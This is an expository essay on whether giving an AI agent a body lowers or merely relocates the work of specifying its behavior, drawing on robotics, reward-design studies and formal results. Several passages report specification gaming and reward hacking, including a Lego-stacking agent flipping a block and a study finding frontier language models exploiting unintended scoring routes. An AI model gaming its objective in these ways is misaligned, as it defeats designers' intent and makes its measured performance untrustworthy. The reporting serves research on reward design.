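# Does giving an AI a body reduce the total work of specifying its behavior, or only move it?

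## The claim that a body saves specification, and the objection that it only moves it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to do something without programming the behavior step by step. The machine tries things, a formula called the reward function scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine toward higher scores. A person usually has to write the reward function, and writing a good one is hard. Since the 1990s, researchers in embodied artificial intelligence, who build agents with physical bodies and study what the bodies contribute to behavior, have argued that a suitable body makes the rest of the design simpler. The obvious objection is that someone has to choose the body.

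Two walking machines illustrate the argument. Honda's humanoid Asimo was for years the standard example of conventional robotics. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes how Asimo's software planned a trajectory for every joint, stiff and powerful motors made the joints follow it, and an active control scheme kept the robot upright. At the other extreme is the passive dynamic walker, which the engineer Tad McGeer described in 1990. It has no motors, sensors or computer, and it walks down a slope because gravity swings its legs like pendulums. It can only walk down slopes of certain angles, whereas Asimo could also climb stairs.

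Nobody wrote a controller for McGeer's walker. A controller, or policy, is the rule that maps what an agent senses to what it does. In most robots it is part of a sensorimotor loop, in which the world affects the sensors, the policy picks an action, the motors carry it out, and the changed world affects the sensors again. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, write this loop as a product of probabilities. One factor, the policy, gives the probability of each action given the current sensor reading and the controller's internal state, and someone has to write or train it. Another factor, P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ), gives the probability of the next sensor reading given the current reading and action. In a physical robot nobody programs this factor. It follows from how heavy the legs are, how much the floor grips, and where the sensors sit. A body's morphology is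 its shape, materials and joints, together with the placement of its sensors and motors.

Learning rarely starts from nothing, either. A prior is anything a designer builds in beforehand, such as the structure of a neural network, a starting gait, a pretrained model, or a set of recorded human motions to imitate.

### Why a wrong reward matters

The reward function is often the shortest of these pieces, but it causes much of the worry. In *We need a field of reward function design*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. It gets better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the signs changes almost nothing in the code, but makes the program get better at losing instead.

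DeepMind (2020) described an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over and got the reward without stacking anything. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not want. DeepMind's researchers had by then gathered about 60 examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a drone that gets its reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

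AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, in eight settings that each offered an unintended way to get a high score. Every frontier model they tested used it at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open-weight models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate by 32% to 170%. Learning to exploit rewards may also make models misaligned in other ways, which Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. An old argument about walking machines bears on alignment because anything that shrank the part of a design where such mistakes happen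 would be useful.

### Cheap design

The best-known statement of the case for bodies is the principle of cheap design. Pfeifer and Bongard (2006), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, hold that if builders let agents exploit their ecological niche, meaning the surroundings in which they have to work, "their design and construction will be much easier". That claim covers building the whole agent as well as programming it. On control specifically, Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005), in *New Robotics*, write that "The better the exploitation of the dynamics, the simpler the control". Langer and Ay quote a later version of that sentence, by Pfeifer and Gómez. Work that the body does in place of a brain or controller is usually called morphological computation, though whether "computation" is the right word is disputed.

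Pfeifer and Bongard illustrate the principle with their "Swiss robots", small machines that tidy an arena full of Styrofoam cubes. The robots have only simple reflexes for avoiding obstacles. They drive around, pushing cubes as they go, and heaps form. This requires none of the vision and planning that a robot would need to find each cube, look for the nearest heap and carry the cube there. *Co-design of Neural and Muscle Network based on Embodied Perceptron Representation* (2026) goes further, describing a robot that learned to walk with as few as one neuron in its controller.

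Evidence of this kind supports a claim about controllers. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) uses "cheap design" to mean a controller of low complexity relative to the complexity of the behavior. The stronger reduction claim is that embodiment lowers total specification, because physics produces part of the behavior without anyone having to specify it. Specification here means everything a designer must fix so that an agent behaves as wanted: body, sensors, priors, training setup and reward.

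A one-neuron controller does not show that a body reduces the total work of specification, since the body around it may have taken a lot of work to find. It also does not show that a body makes the reward easier to specify. McGeer's walker cannot show this either, because it has no reward function. Pfeifer and colleagues include a design principle on "value", which covers what makes an agent do anything and what tells it whether an action was good, but they concede that the field has no generally accepted solution to this problem.

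### The objection

Somebody chose the passive walker's leg lengths and decided that it needed wide feet and elastic heels. Pfeifer and Bongard themselves mention how much attention went into its shape and materials. For a robot that learns to walk, somebody picked the sensors and the starting behavior. For an agent rewarded for keeping internal variables such as energy or temperature near target values, somebody picked those values, called setpoints. The conservation claim generalizes from such cases. It holds that embodiment leaves the total work of specification unchanged and only moves it between parts of the design. On this view, an engineer who deletes a thousand lines of control code and then spends a year adjusting feet has saved no work, only made it harder to see by moving it from the code into the body.

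The Swiss robots illustrate this objection. They work only if the cubes have the right size and weight, walls keep the robots from driving away, and the floor is flat and gives the tires the right friction. Pfeifer and Bongard describe this dependence on the niche as a trade-off of cheap design, meaning that it limits where the robots can work. Somebody also had to get each of these conditions right.

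The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning makes these choices easy to overlook. In *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, Martin locates the body in both the dynamics that carry the agent and its environment from one state to the next and the interface of observations and actions between them. Practitioners mostly treat both as fixed features of an environment that a human provides. In Mountain Car, a textbook exercise, a car has to use its momentum to get up a hill. The momentum counts as part of the environment, and whoever built the exercise made sure it would always be available. Someone who compared only policies and reward functions would record a saving but miss the design work that made it possible.

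Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) make this objection most forcefully in *Glamour muscles*. They respond to embodiment advocates' claim that a robot, unlike a program fed a fixed dataset, controls its own inputs by moving around. They argue that this is at most an argument about efficiency, because a large enough dataset of the right observations would teach a disembodied program the same things, perhaps more slowly. They add that the robot controls less than it seems to, since its design determines what it can sense and which actions it can take, and that humans must build and maintain its body, whereas living bodies form and maintain themselves.

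Their argument is strong against its target, the idea that having a body amounts to a different kind of intelligence. It is weaker against the claim that a body reduces the work of specification, since that claim requires only a gain in efficiency. But the gain they concede is that an agent learns faster from data, which doesn't necessarily reduce the number of decisions its designer must make. They also don't measure human labor, so their paper shows that people still have work to do but not how much.

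In their own counterexample, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy only to those that showed a desired sensitivity to sound. The circuits developed working sound sensors that Pask had not designed. He still had to specify the reward, by choosing sensitivity to sound as the goal and rationing the energy accordingly.

### Four meanings of "conserved"

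Whether the conservation claim is true depends on what "conserved" means. It could mean at least four things:

- A mathematical identity: for a given behavior the total is one fixed number, and every design that produces the behavior adds up to it.
- A lower bound on average: taken over all possible designs, the specification needed cannot fall below some floor, though particular bodies may still be bargains.
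- An observed trade-off: in the robots people have built or simulated, simpler controllers tend to come with more elaborate bodies.
- Equal human labor: engineers put in about the same hours whichever part of the design they work on.

The identity is the boldest of these, and taken literally it is false, because any designer can waste effort by adding a reward term that does nothing. It would have to be restated for the design that takes the least work for each body, and then proved. Exact results do exist for parts of the problem. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates one that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999: the best policy stays the same if a designer adds to the reward a term of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on future reward. A designer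 can therefore put hints into the reward without changing which behavior is optimal. But the theorem does not measure the work of finding a helpful φ, which a law of conservation would have to count.

A bound averaged over all conceivable worlds could be true and still be of little interest to an engineer. Engineers build robots for this world, where things fall down and, as Pfeifer and colleagues remark about wheels, the ground is mostly flat.

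The trade-off between body and controller has the most direct evidence. *The Morphology-Control Trade-Off* (2025) reports cases in soft robots where a more complex body allows a simpler controller, and the reverse. Langer and Ay find the same trade-off in simulated agents that learn to avoid the walls of a racetrack. But knowing that more of one allows less of the other doesn't tell us how much less. If one spring replaces a thousand lines of code, the trade-off holds, and the total work of specification has probably fallen.

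It is also unclear whether "the body's share" is a well-defined quantity. In *Beyond Task Reward*, Zhang (2026) took two simulated soft robots whose rewards differed by 0.2% and replaced their trained controllers with a simple rhythmic drive that used no sensing. The first robot kept a score of 5.93 and the second 2.12. With a different, equally simple drive, the order reversed, and the first scored 1.66 and the second 2.06. Zhang concludes that the retained competence belongs to a body together with a stated family of controllers, and can't be divided into a body's share and a controller's share. This is a problem both for the claim that specification moved from one to the other in equal amounts and for any estimate of how much the body saved.

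Labor can differ from all of these. A leg length is a single number that takes one line to write down but might take months to find. Conversely, an engineer who buys a finished robot gets a very detailed body without doing any of the design work.

### Who counts as the designer

Counting hours of work also requires deciding whose hours count, which is easy when an engineer builds the body at a workbench. In Zhang's study, a genetic algorithm designed the bodies. In each run it tried 60 designs, mutating them and keeping the better half, and trained a controller for each one. Zhang still chose the five-by-five grid, the four kinds of building block, the mutation rate, the training budget and the score that ranked the candidates, and dropped two tasks on which the pilot runs made no progress. Automated search replaces many small decisions with a few large ones and a computing bill. *Evolutionary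 Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) suggests that such search is also unreliable, since it reports that evolving bodies and controllers together consistently fails to select for the bodies' potential.

Pfeifer and colleagues call evolution a "blind" designer and an extremely powerful one. *Body schema or the body as its own best model* (2022) recounts an experiment in which a dead trout, placed in the right sort of vortices, swam upstream. No person specified the trout's body, and a roboticist who copies it only has to measure a fish to get the result of evolution's very long search. The copy saves a great deal of work if only human work counts, but almost none if evolution's work counts too. For someone worried about designers' mistakes, human work is what matters, provided it includes specifying the search space and the objective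 for any automated search.

Once an engineer, a search algorithm or evolution has fixed a leg's length and mass distribution, gravity produces the swing, so a few numbers yield a whole trajectory that nobody had to specify. In a simulator somebody did have to program gravity, but that work is done once and serves every robot that will ever run there. This is the best reason to think that the conservation claim will not hold exactly. The designer still has to choose which physics to use, and as the Swiss robots show, that can mean getting the cubes, the walls, the floor and the tires all right at once.

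## Ways to measure total design effort

Deciding whether a body saves work or only moves it requires a common unit for the effort that goes into legs, sensors and reward terms. There are at least four candidates: how long the written design is, how narrowly the designer has to choose, how many attempts the search takes, and how many hours people spend. These measures often give different results, so two people can agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether its body saved work.

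### Description length

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write down a design in a fixed language. For a robot that learns, the total is

L(body) + L(sensors | body) + L(prior | body, sensors) + L(reward | body, sensors, prior)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each part costs only what the parts before it leave open. If the drawing of a leg already shows the knee, it takes very few bits to add that the knee contains an angle sensor. The training setup (the learning algorithm, its settings and the simulator) needs a fifth term, unless the designs under comparison all share it.

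The control engineering paper *Feedback Can Reduce the Specification Complexity of Motor Programs* (Egerstedt and Brockett, 2003) defines the specification complexity of a task as the length in bits of the shortest instructions that take a machine from its starting state to its goal. A list of n instructions, each chosen from A possibilities, takes n·log₂A bits. The paper's running example is a set of printed driving directions. A driver told to "Turn right onto Quincy Street" uses feedback by continuing until the street sign appears, so the directions don't need a separate instruction for every intersection on the way.

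In the extreme case, feedback reduces the trip to one instruction, a rule that gives the correct move at every intersection on the map. Counting instructions overstates this saving. With 1,000 intersections and three possible moves at each, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, so picking one takes about 1,585 bits, at least as many as spelling out the longest route that never visits an intersection twice. Egerstedt and Brockett prove that feedback does reduce the bits needed when the machine can cross most of the map blindly and use its sensors only in a small region around the goal. Their theorem takes the street signs and the driver's eyesight as given, so it doesn't count the effort of providing them.

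A wordy description can be any length, so the natural thing to count is the shortest one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* presents the theorem that justifies adding up the parts:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x\*) = K(y) + K(x | y\*), up to a constant,

where x\* is the shortest program for x. Applying it three times gives the sum of four terms above. It also means that the order doesn't matter for the total. A designer could start with the reward and then describe the body given the reward. The shares would change, though, because whatever information the body and the reward have in common goes on the bill of whichever comes first. This is another reason to doubt that "the body's share" is a well-defined quantity.

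This theorem establishes that the parts of one design add up to the whole of that design. It doesn't prove the conservation claim, because a different design for the same behavior can have a different total.

The choice of language is a bigger problem. According to the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as its example and notes that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

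The interesting parts of a robot design are too short for description length to measure them reliably, because the length depends on the language used. Kolmogorov, in a passage that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes, expected reasonable languages to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, but eight reward weights at eight bits each come to only 64 bits. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given sequence some machine makes its complexity minimal, so someone who favors a springy leg could always pick a language that describes it in one letter. Comparing both designs in the same language doesn't solve this, since a change of language can shift the difference between their lengths by up to twice the most that the two languages can disagree about a single design.

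This constant also includes the physics of the world. If a computer can simulate any physical process, as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle states, then a language with gravity and friction built in can shorten a description by at most the length of a physics simulator. That saving is negligible for an enormous design, but for a single leg it might be the entire saving that advocates of embodiment have in mind. Whether it counts depends on whether the simulator is part of the language or part of the design.

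In practice, people count lines of code instead of computing K, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. *Silicon Language* (2026), which describes a system for sharing skills between robots, reports 75,560 lines. That total includes 3,241 lines that a tool generated from diagrams and excludes drivers from other companies. It replaces an earlier figure of 300,000 that an audit did not support.

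Even a perfect count of bits would miss the months that a short number such as a spring constant can take to find.

### Selection bits

Selection bits measure how much of a design's specification is needed for it to work. They equal minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of candidate designs that work. A spring constant written to ten binary digits always takes ten bits to write down, but it counts as ten selection bits only if the robot needs all ten digits, and as close to zero if the robot would walk with almost any spring.

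The same formula appears in biology, where it is called "functional information". Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), writing with enzymes and minerals in mind, credit it to Szostak and coworkers in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. A strand of RNA ten letters long, with four possible letters at each position, has about a million possible sequences, so writing one down takes 20 bits. The selection bits are also 20 if only one sequence does the required job, but they fall to 2 if a quarter of the sequences do it, even though the strand is the same length.

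Suppose a designer wants a robot to walk and already has a stiff leg. With this leg, 1 in 2¹² reward settings produces walking, so specifying the reward takes 12 bits. With a good springy leg, 1 in 2⁴ does, so the reward takes 4 bits. But springy legs vary in length and stiffness, and only some are good, so the designer must also specify the leg. If 1 in 2⁵ is good, that takes 5 bits, and embodiment reduces the total from 12 bits to 9. If only 1 in 2¹⁰ is good, it takes 10 bits, and embodiment raises the total to 14.

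A good leg saves 8 bits on the reward, so selecting one breaks even if one leg in 256 is good. The real fraction could be higher or lower. There is a provable lower bound on selection bits, but it holds only on average. Whether total design effort is conserved depends on how far the spring can be from ideal and still help, compared with how much slack a good spring allows in the reward.

The total of 14 assumes that the designer insists on a good leg. If the designer accepts any leg, and every other springy leg is as hard to reward as the stiff one, the fraction of all leg and reward pairs that walk corresponds to about 11.7 bits, slightly less than for the stiff leg alone. Most of these working pairs combine a mediocre leg with a very carefully chosen reward. Having more bodies to choose from therefore does little harm if the designer doesn't have to use a good one.

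These numbers depend on what counts as a candidate. If a reward weight works anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, widening the range it is drawn from a thousandfold adds about 10 bits, even though the robot is no harder to build. Designers who report selection bits should therefore also report the range and justify it with a reason they could have given before seeing the results.

The fraction of reward functions that work means little unless the learning algorithm and its settings are fixed. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) compared 5,196 reward functions for a small simulated task in which an agent must keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They ranked the functions by how well agents learned with them, then changed the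 learning algorithm's discount factor or learning rate and ranked them again. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. One reward function did more than seven times as well with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

The criterion for working needs the same care. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes reward functions, a learning algorithm trains on them, and the language model revises them. In simulated humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two human raters judged all nine unnatural, and scripted policies that hopped while facing backward or rocked in place earned about as much reward. Roughly one policy in seven worked by the benchmark's standard, but a designer who wanted something like human walking would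 have accepted none of them. The 67 policies are not a random sample of possible designs, so neither figure can be converted into selection bits, but the gap between the two standards is large.

Wong and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate functional information for most systems biologists care about, because it requires knowing how well every possible configuration would perform. Robot designers can estimate it by sampling a few thousand springs and reward settings in a simulator and counting the successes, as long as successes aren't so rare that the sample contains none.

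### Search cost

Search effort is the work the designer puts into attempts, measured in training runs, simulator hours or physical prototypes. If the designer guesses at random, a choice worth k selection bits takes 2ᵏ guesses on average. But the total for several parts depends on whether the designer can test them separately. If dropping a leg on the floor and watching it bounce is enough to tell whether it is good, the trials needed to find a leg and a reward add up. If only a full training run reveals a good leg, they multiply. Assuming that bad springy legs never walk, the average number of trials in the springy-leg example is as follows.

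| Design | Selection bits | Trials if legs are testable alone | Trials if leg and reward need joint testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff leg | 12 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Springy leg, 1 in 32 good | 9 | 48 | 512 |
| Springy leg, 1 in 1,024 good | 14 | 1,040 | 16,384 |

Although the springy leg in the bottom row takes 2 more bits to specify than the stiff one, it needs about a quarter as many trials if the legs can be tested on their own. However, 1,024 of those trials each require a different leg. If someone has to machine each one, the stiff leg, with its 4,096 simulated training runs, is probably the better choice.

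Real designers don't guess at random, and published searches are much shorter than these. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates one round in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for making a simulated robot arm press a button. Each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. A full search in the paper's comparison could use 40 training runs.

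The training time for one run varies from minutes to days. The agents that Booth and colleagues trained with deep reinforcement learning took between 3 and 11 minutes each. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which simulates people's arm movements when they use computers, a run may take 12 to 72 hours. One experiment in that paper repeated each reward configuration seven times, which adds up to between 84 and 504 hours of training per configuration, although the runs can be done in parallel.

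*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) provides the most detailed search record. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, ran more than 70 experiments in fourteen waves to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk on rough ground. Much of the trouble in the first six waves came from the training setup rather than the reward. The simulator kept freezing, apparently because the terrain contained boxes and stairs, and the agent had to rule out several other explanations first. A count of reward revisions would have missed this work.

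In the seventh wave the agent copied four reward terms from openly available code, including one for a diagonal gait and one for symmetry between the joints. This made the reward noticeably longer in bits but took little effort, because other people had already worked out what to reward. With some of the first weights, however, the robot collapsed immediately, and the best result came only in the twelfth wave, after many changes to the weights. Choosing weights for copied terms can therefore take a lot of work, even though the weights add few bits to the reward.

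Search effort also depends on who is searching. A lucky or experienced engineer finds the same spring in fewer attempts. There is also no obvious way to compare a GPU-hour with a broken prototype, except by converting both into money.

### Human labor

People complain most about the hours that design takes, but researchers have mostly measured other things. In Khandelwal and Gupta's project, a human set the broad goals and the agent did most of the rest, so a long search doesn't necessarily require much human work. Papers also leave out much of the design process. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on learning to drive and found only one that thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. For eight publications, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had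 used some form of trial and error.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, work on the hungry-and-thirsty task for an hour each. The first twelve participants struggled so much that the researchers shrank the grid from 6×6 to 4×4.

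Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task. In at least some layouts of food and water, the policy that earned the most reward was not the best policy for staying fed. The usual mistake was to rank the four situations from worst to best and assign numbers in that order, forgetting that the agent adds up its reward over time. One participant's numbers made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 68% had tried another that did substantially better with at least one standard algorithm.

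If each of the four numbers comes from the nine values that Booth and colleagues used in their large comparison, the whole reward can be written in less than 13 bits. Most of the participants still couldn't get it right in an hour. Much of their effort was also unnecessary. The available algorithms could learn from a plain reward that is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants added hints anyway. Hours of labor therefore measure the work designers do, which may be much more than the design requires.

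The study used one toy task and fixed the session length, so it doesn't show how long it takes to write a correct reward. An earlier study, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), timed people writing rewards for grid navigation, either one environment at a time or all at once. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of a simulated moon lander. Five of them worked with ordinary feedback and changed the weights 50 times on average. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences, and they averaged 44 changes. Landers trained on the second group's rewards touched down on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the first group. The second group also reported a workload about 30% lower on a standard questionnaire.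 The score therefore led to much better rewards but only slightly fewer adjustments, though with groups this small the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

The best timing of labor on real robots is in *RoboLineage* (2026). The robots learn from human demonstrations instead of a reward, so the work consists of collecting attempts, judging them and deciding which ones to train on. Two operators did this in 12 matched sessions of 30 attempts each, once with the laboratory's usual scripts and once with AI agents preparing the decisions. The usual method took 130.2 minutes of active work per session, including 40.5 minutes physically collecting the data and 59.2 reviewing it. With the agents, the total fell to 54.3 minutes, but collection still took 40.6, so the saving came from reviewing and other desk work. The timings exclude GPU time and the one-time job of connecting a new robot or learning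 system, which would include much of the work of adding a new body.

AI is quickly changing both the hours and the lines of code needed to program a robot. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers who weren't roboticists formed two teams, one with access to Claude and one without, and programmed a robot dog to fetch a ball. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), also in *Project Fetch*, later gave most of the same tasks to a newer Claude model working almost alone. On the four tasks that everyone completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181, and the newer model under 10. The team without Claude wrote 1,136 lines of code in total, the team with Claude 10,309, and the newer model 1,045. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the other team but finished the four tasks in half the time, so ranking the two human teams by lines of code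 would reverse their ranking by hours.

The robot dog came from a manufacturer, and none of the tasks involved designing its body or its low-level control. If AI speeds up coding more than it speeds up hardware work, moving work from the controller into the body could save hours one year and waste them the next, even if neither design changed. This is a serious drawback of using labor hours to test whether specification is conserved, though perhaps not of using them to plan a robot project with a deadline.

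The hours spent on design are also hard to reconstruct afterwards. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) used activity logs to estimate how much human effort had gone into a project by AI coding agents. The estimate was about 7, 24 or 60 hours, depending on how long people were assumed to spend reading. *CaP-X* (2026) reports that experts needed a few hours to write robot programs by hand for simple tasks such as stacking cubes, and that the effort varied sharply with complexity. *Silicon Language* lists development times for three robot capabilities but does not calculate a speedup, because some of the times cover building a capability from scratch and others cover only adapting an existing one. The same problem would affect any comparison between the effort of designing a new body and that of designing a new reward for an old one.

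### What a full measurement would need

No study has measured the total effort of designing the body, sensors, prior, training setup and reward for the same behavior. The reward studies start with a finished body, and the studies of real robots start after someone has bought the machine and, in the case of *RoboLineage*, connected it.

A study that did so would begin by fixing the behavior and the test for it, for example walking a set distance over stated terrain without falling, with human judges to reject policies that pass by hopping backward. Several teams of similar experience would then build toward that standard. Some would have to use a given stiff-legged robot, and others would be free to design springy legs. Each team would keep a record, as the work happened, of the following:

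- every decision that ended up in the final design, the part it belongs to, and the range of options the team considered beforehand
- every training run, simulator crash and broken prototype, including those for designs that the team abandoned
- hours of work by each person on each part, timed live, with the work of AI agents listed separately
- anything bought or copied, with its price and where it came from

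Afterwards the researchers would draw bodies and reward settings at random from the recorded ranges, train on them, and count how many passed. This would give the selection bits for the leg and for the reward given the leg. The springy-leg example used made-up values for both. They would repeat the sampling with a second learning algorithm, since Booth and colleagues' results suggest that the answer could depend on the algorithm. They would also write both final designs in two description languages to check whether the difference in length holds in both.

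Bought and copied parts would need two entries, one for what the team paid and one for what the part originally took to develop, if known. Setup work that later projects can reuse also needs a separate line. *ENPIRE* (2026), which has AI agents improve policies on real robots, counts the human effort of preparing the environment once and spreads it over everything that follows. Sampling random designs would take the most computing. At 12 hours per training run, even 1,000 designs would take 12,000 hours, and if only 1 in 2¹² works, the sample would probably contain no working design.

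## Formal results on moving specification between reward, prior and body

Proofs can settle part of this question without a large experiment. Some exchanges between the reward and the prior are exact, so a designer can move something from the reward into the learner's starting values and get the same behavior. For the body there is only an inequality, which sets a lower bound on the total work of specification across a range of designs. A particular design can still do much better than a bad starting point.

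### Hints in the reward and starting values in the learner

A robot that earns reward only at its goal may wander for a long time before finding it. Designers therefore add extra rewards that guide the robot toward the goal, a practice called shaping. But if the robot earns a point for each step toward the goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it may earn the most reward by walking back and forth forever.

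Hints of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) avoid this problem, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Rewarding an agent for bringing its temperature closer to a setpoint comes close to this form. The agent gains a state's potential, Φ(s), when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so walking in circles gains nothing. Over an endless run, the discounted hints add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the hints can't change which policy is best.

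A hint based on a potential preserves the best policy for any transition probabilities, and therefore for any body, although it may slow learning for some robots. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of hint may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the world. The body is part of that world, so a designer who knows it well can safely use hints that would be risky in general. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

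A designer can also leave these hints out of the reward and put them into the learner, as Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The proof concerns Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. After every step the agent corrects one entry by a fraction of the error

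r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward for that step and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. One learner starts with a table of zeros and receives the hints. Another starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s and receives no hints. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that Φ is 2 in the current state and 5 in the next, and that the task itself pays nothing for this step. The first learner's error is just the hint, 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second learner's error is also 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, because its table already contains the same numbers. Both tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by exactly Φ, and the argument repeats at the next step. Φ(s) raises every action in a state equally, so it doesn't affect how the actions compare. Under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, the two learners behave identically.

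The conservation claim is true for these hints. The designer writes the same function Φ in either place, and a Φ that works in one works in the other, so neither description length nor selection bits change. But only hints can be exchanged this way. The goal can't move into the starting values, because learning overwrites them. An agent that keeps trying every action and never receives any reward will eventually revise all its values toward zero, whatever they were at first.

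Even for hints, the equivalence holds only if both learners have the same experiences and store their values in a table. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls these conditions unrealistically strict, and cites work showing that some kinds of shaping provably speed up agents that learn a model of the world. Wiewiora also warned that if starting values are too low, the time to reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this sensitivity remains even when the potential is the true value of each state, which ought to be the ideal hint. In a 25-by-25 grid, how well the agent used the hint depended on the starting values in its table. A designer therefore has to choose the hints and the starting values together.

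### Preferences as a prior, and the dark room

Active inference, a framework from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, tries to do without reward altogether. The agent has a probabilistic model of the world, and part of the model is a distribution C, its prior preferences, which gives high probability to the states the agent is supposed to reach. The agent judges a plan partly by how much it would learn from it and partly by its risk,

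D_KL[Q(s) ‖ C(s)]

a standard measure of how far the states it predicts under the plan, Q, diverge from the states it prefers.

A designer who already has a reward function R can turn it into preferences by setting C(s) = exp(βR(s))/Z, where β is a positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The risk then equals

−β × (expected reward under Q) − (entropy of Q) + log Z

so a low-risk plan is one with high expected reward and some variety in the states it visits. With a large β, the reward dominates. The designer has not got rid of the reward function, only moved it into the prior and added one more number to choose.

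Experiments and proofs support this algebra. In *Active inference* (2019), a similar conversion made active inference and Bayesian reinforcement learning behave almost identically in FrozenLake, a small grid game. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the match is exact. If preferences are concentrated on the trajectories that earn the most reward, standard active inference can find the best actions only when it plans one step ahead, while a recursive version can find them for any finite horizon. Both results assume that the agent already knows the reward and how its actions change the world.

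Moving specification from the reward to the prior also moves the difficulties of reward design. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preferences. They compared four ways of doing so in a grid navigation task. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their environment worked. The designer has to decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, just as a reward designer has to decide how many hints to put in a reward.

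A more ambitious proposal leaves out the preferences and has the agent avoid surprise, meaning observations to which its model assigns low probability. The standard objection is that such an agent should find a dark room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on the model as well as on the observations. Suppose an agent's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. Each moment of darkness then carries −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits of surprise, and each moment of light only about 0.15, so the agent leaves. If the two probabilities are swapped, it stays, and Friston points out that cave-dwelling animals do the same.

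The reply works, but it makes the agent's behavior depend on its model. Swapping two probabilities in the model reverses the behavior, much as swapping the signs of a reward does. Thornton objects that the principle is true by definition if we can assume whatever model we need, and that it predicts very stupid behavior if we can't. Friston accepts that the principle is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, where animals exist because they are fit to exist. Evolution gave real animals their expectations, but a robot's designer has to supply them, or supply a process that will. *The Problems with Prediction* lists among the dark-room worries whether anyone can specify the surroundings that the agent is supposed to seek instead, which sounds a lot like writing a reward function.

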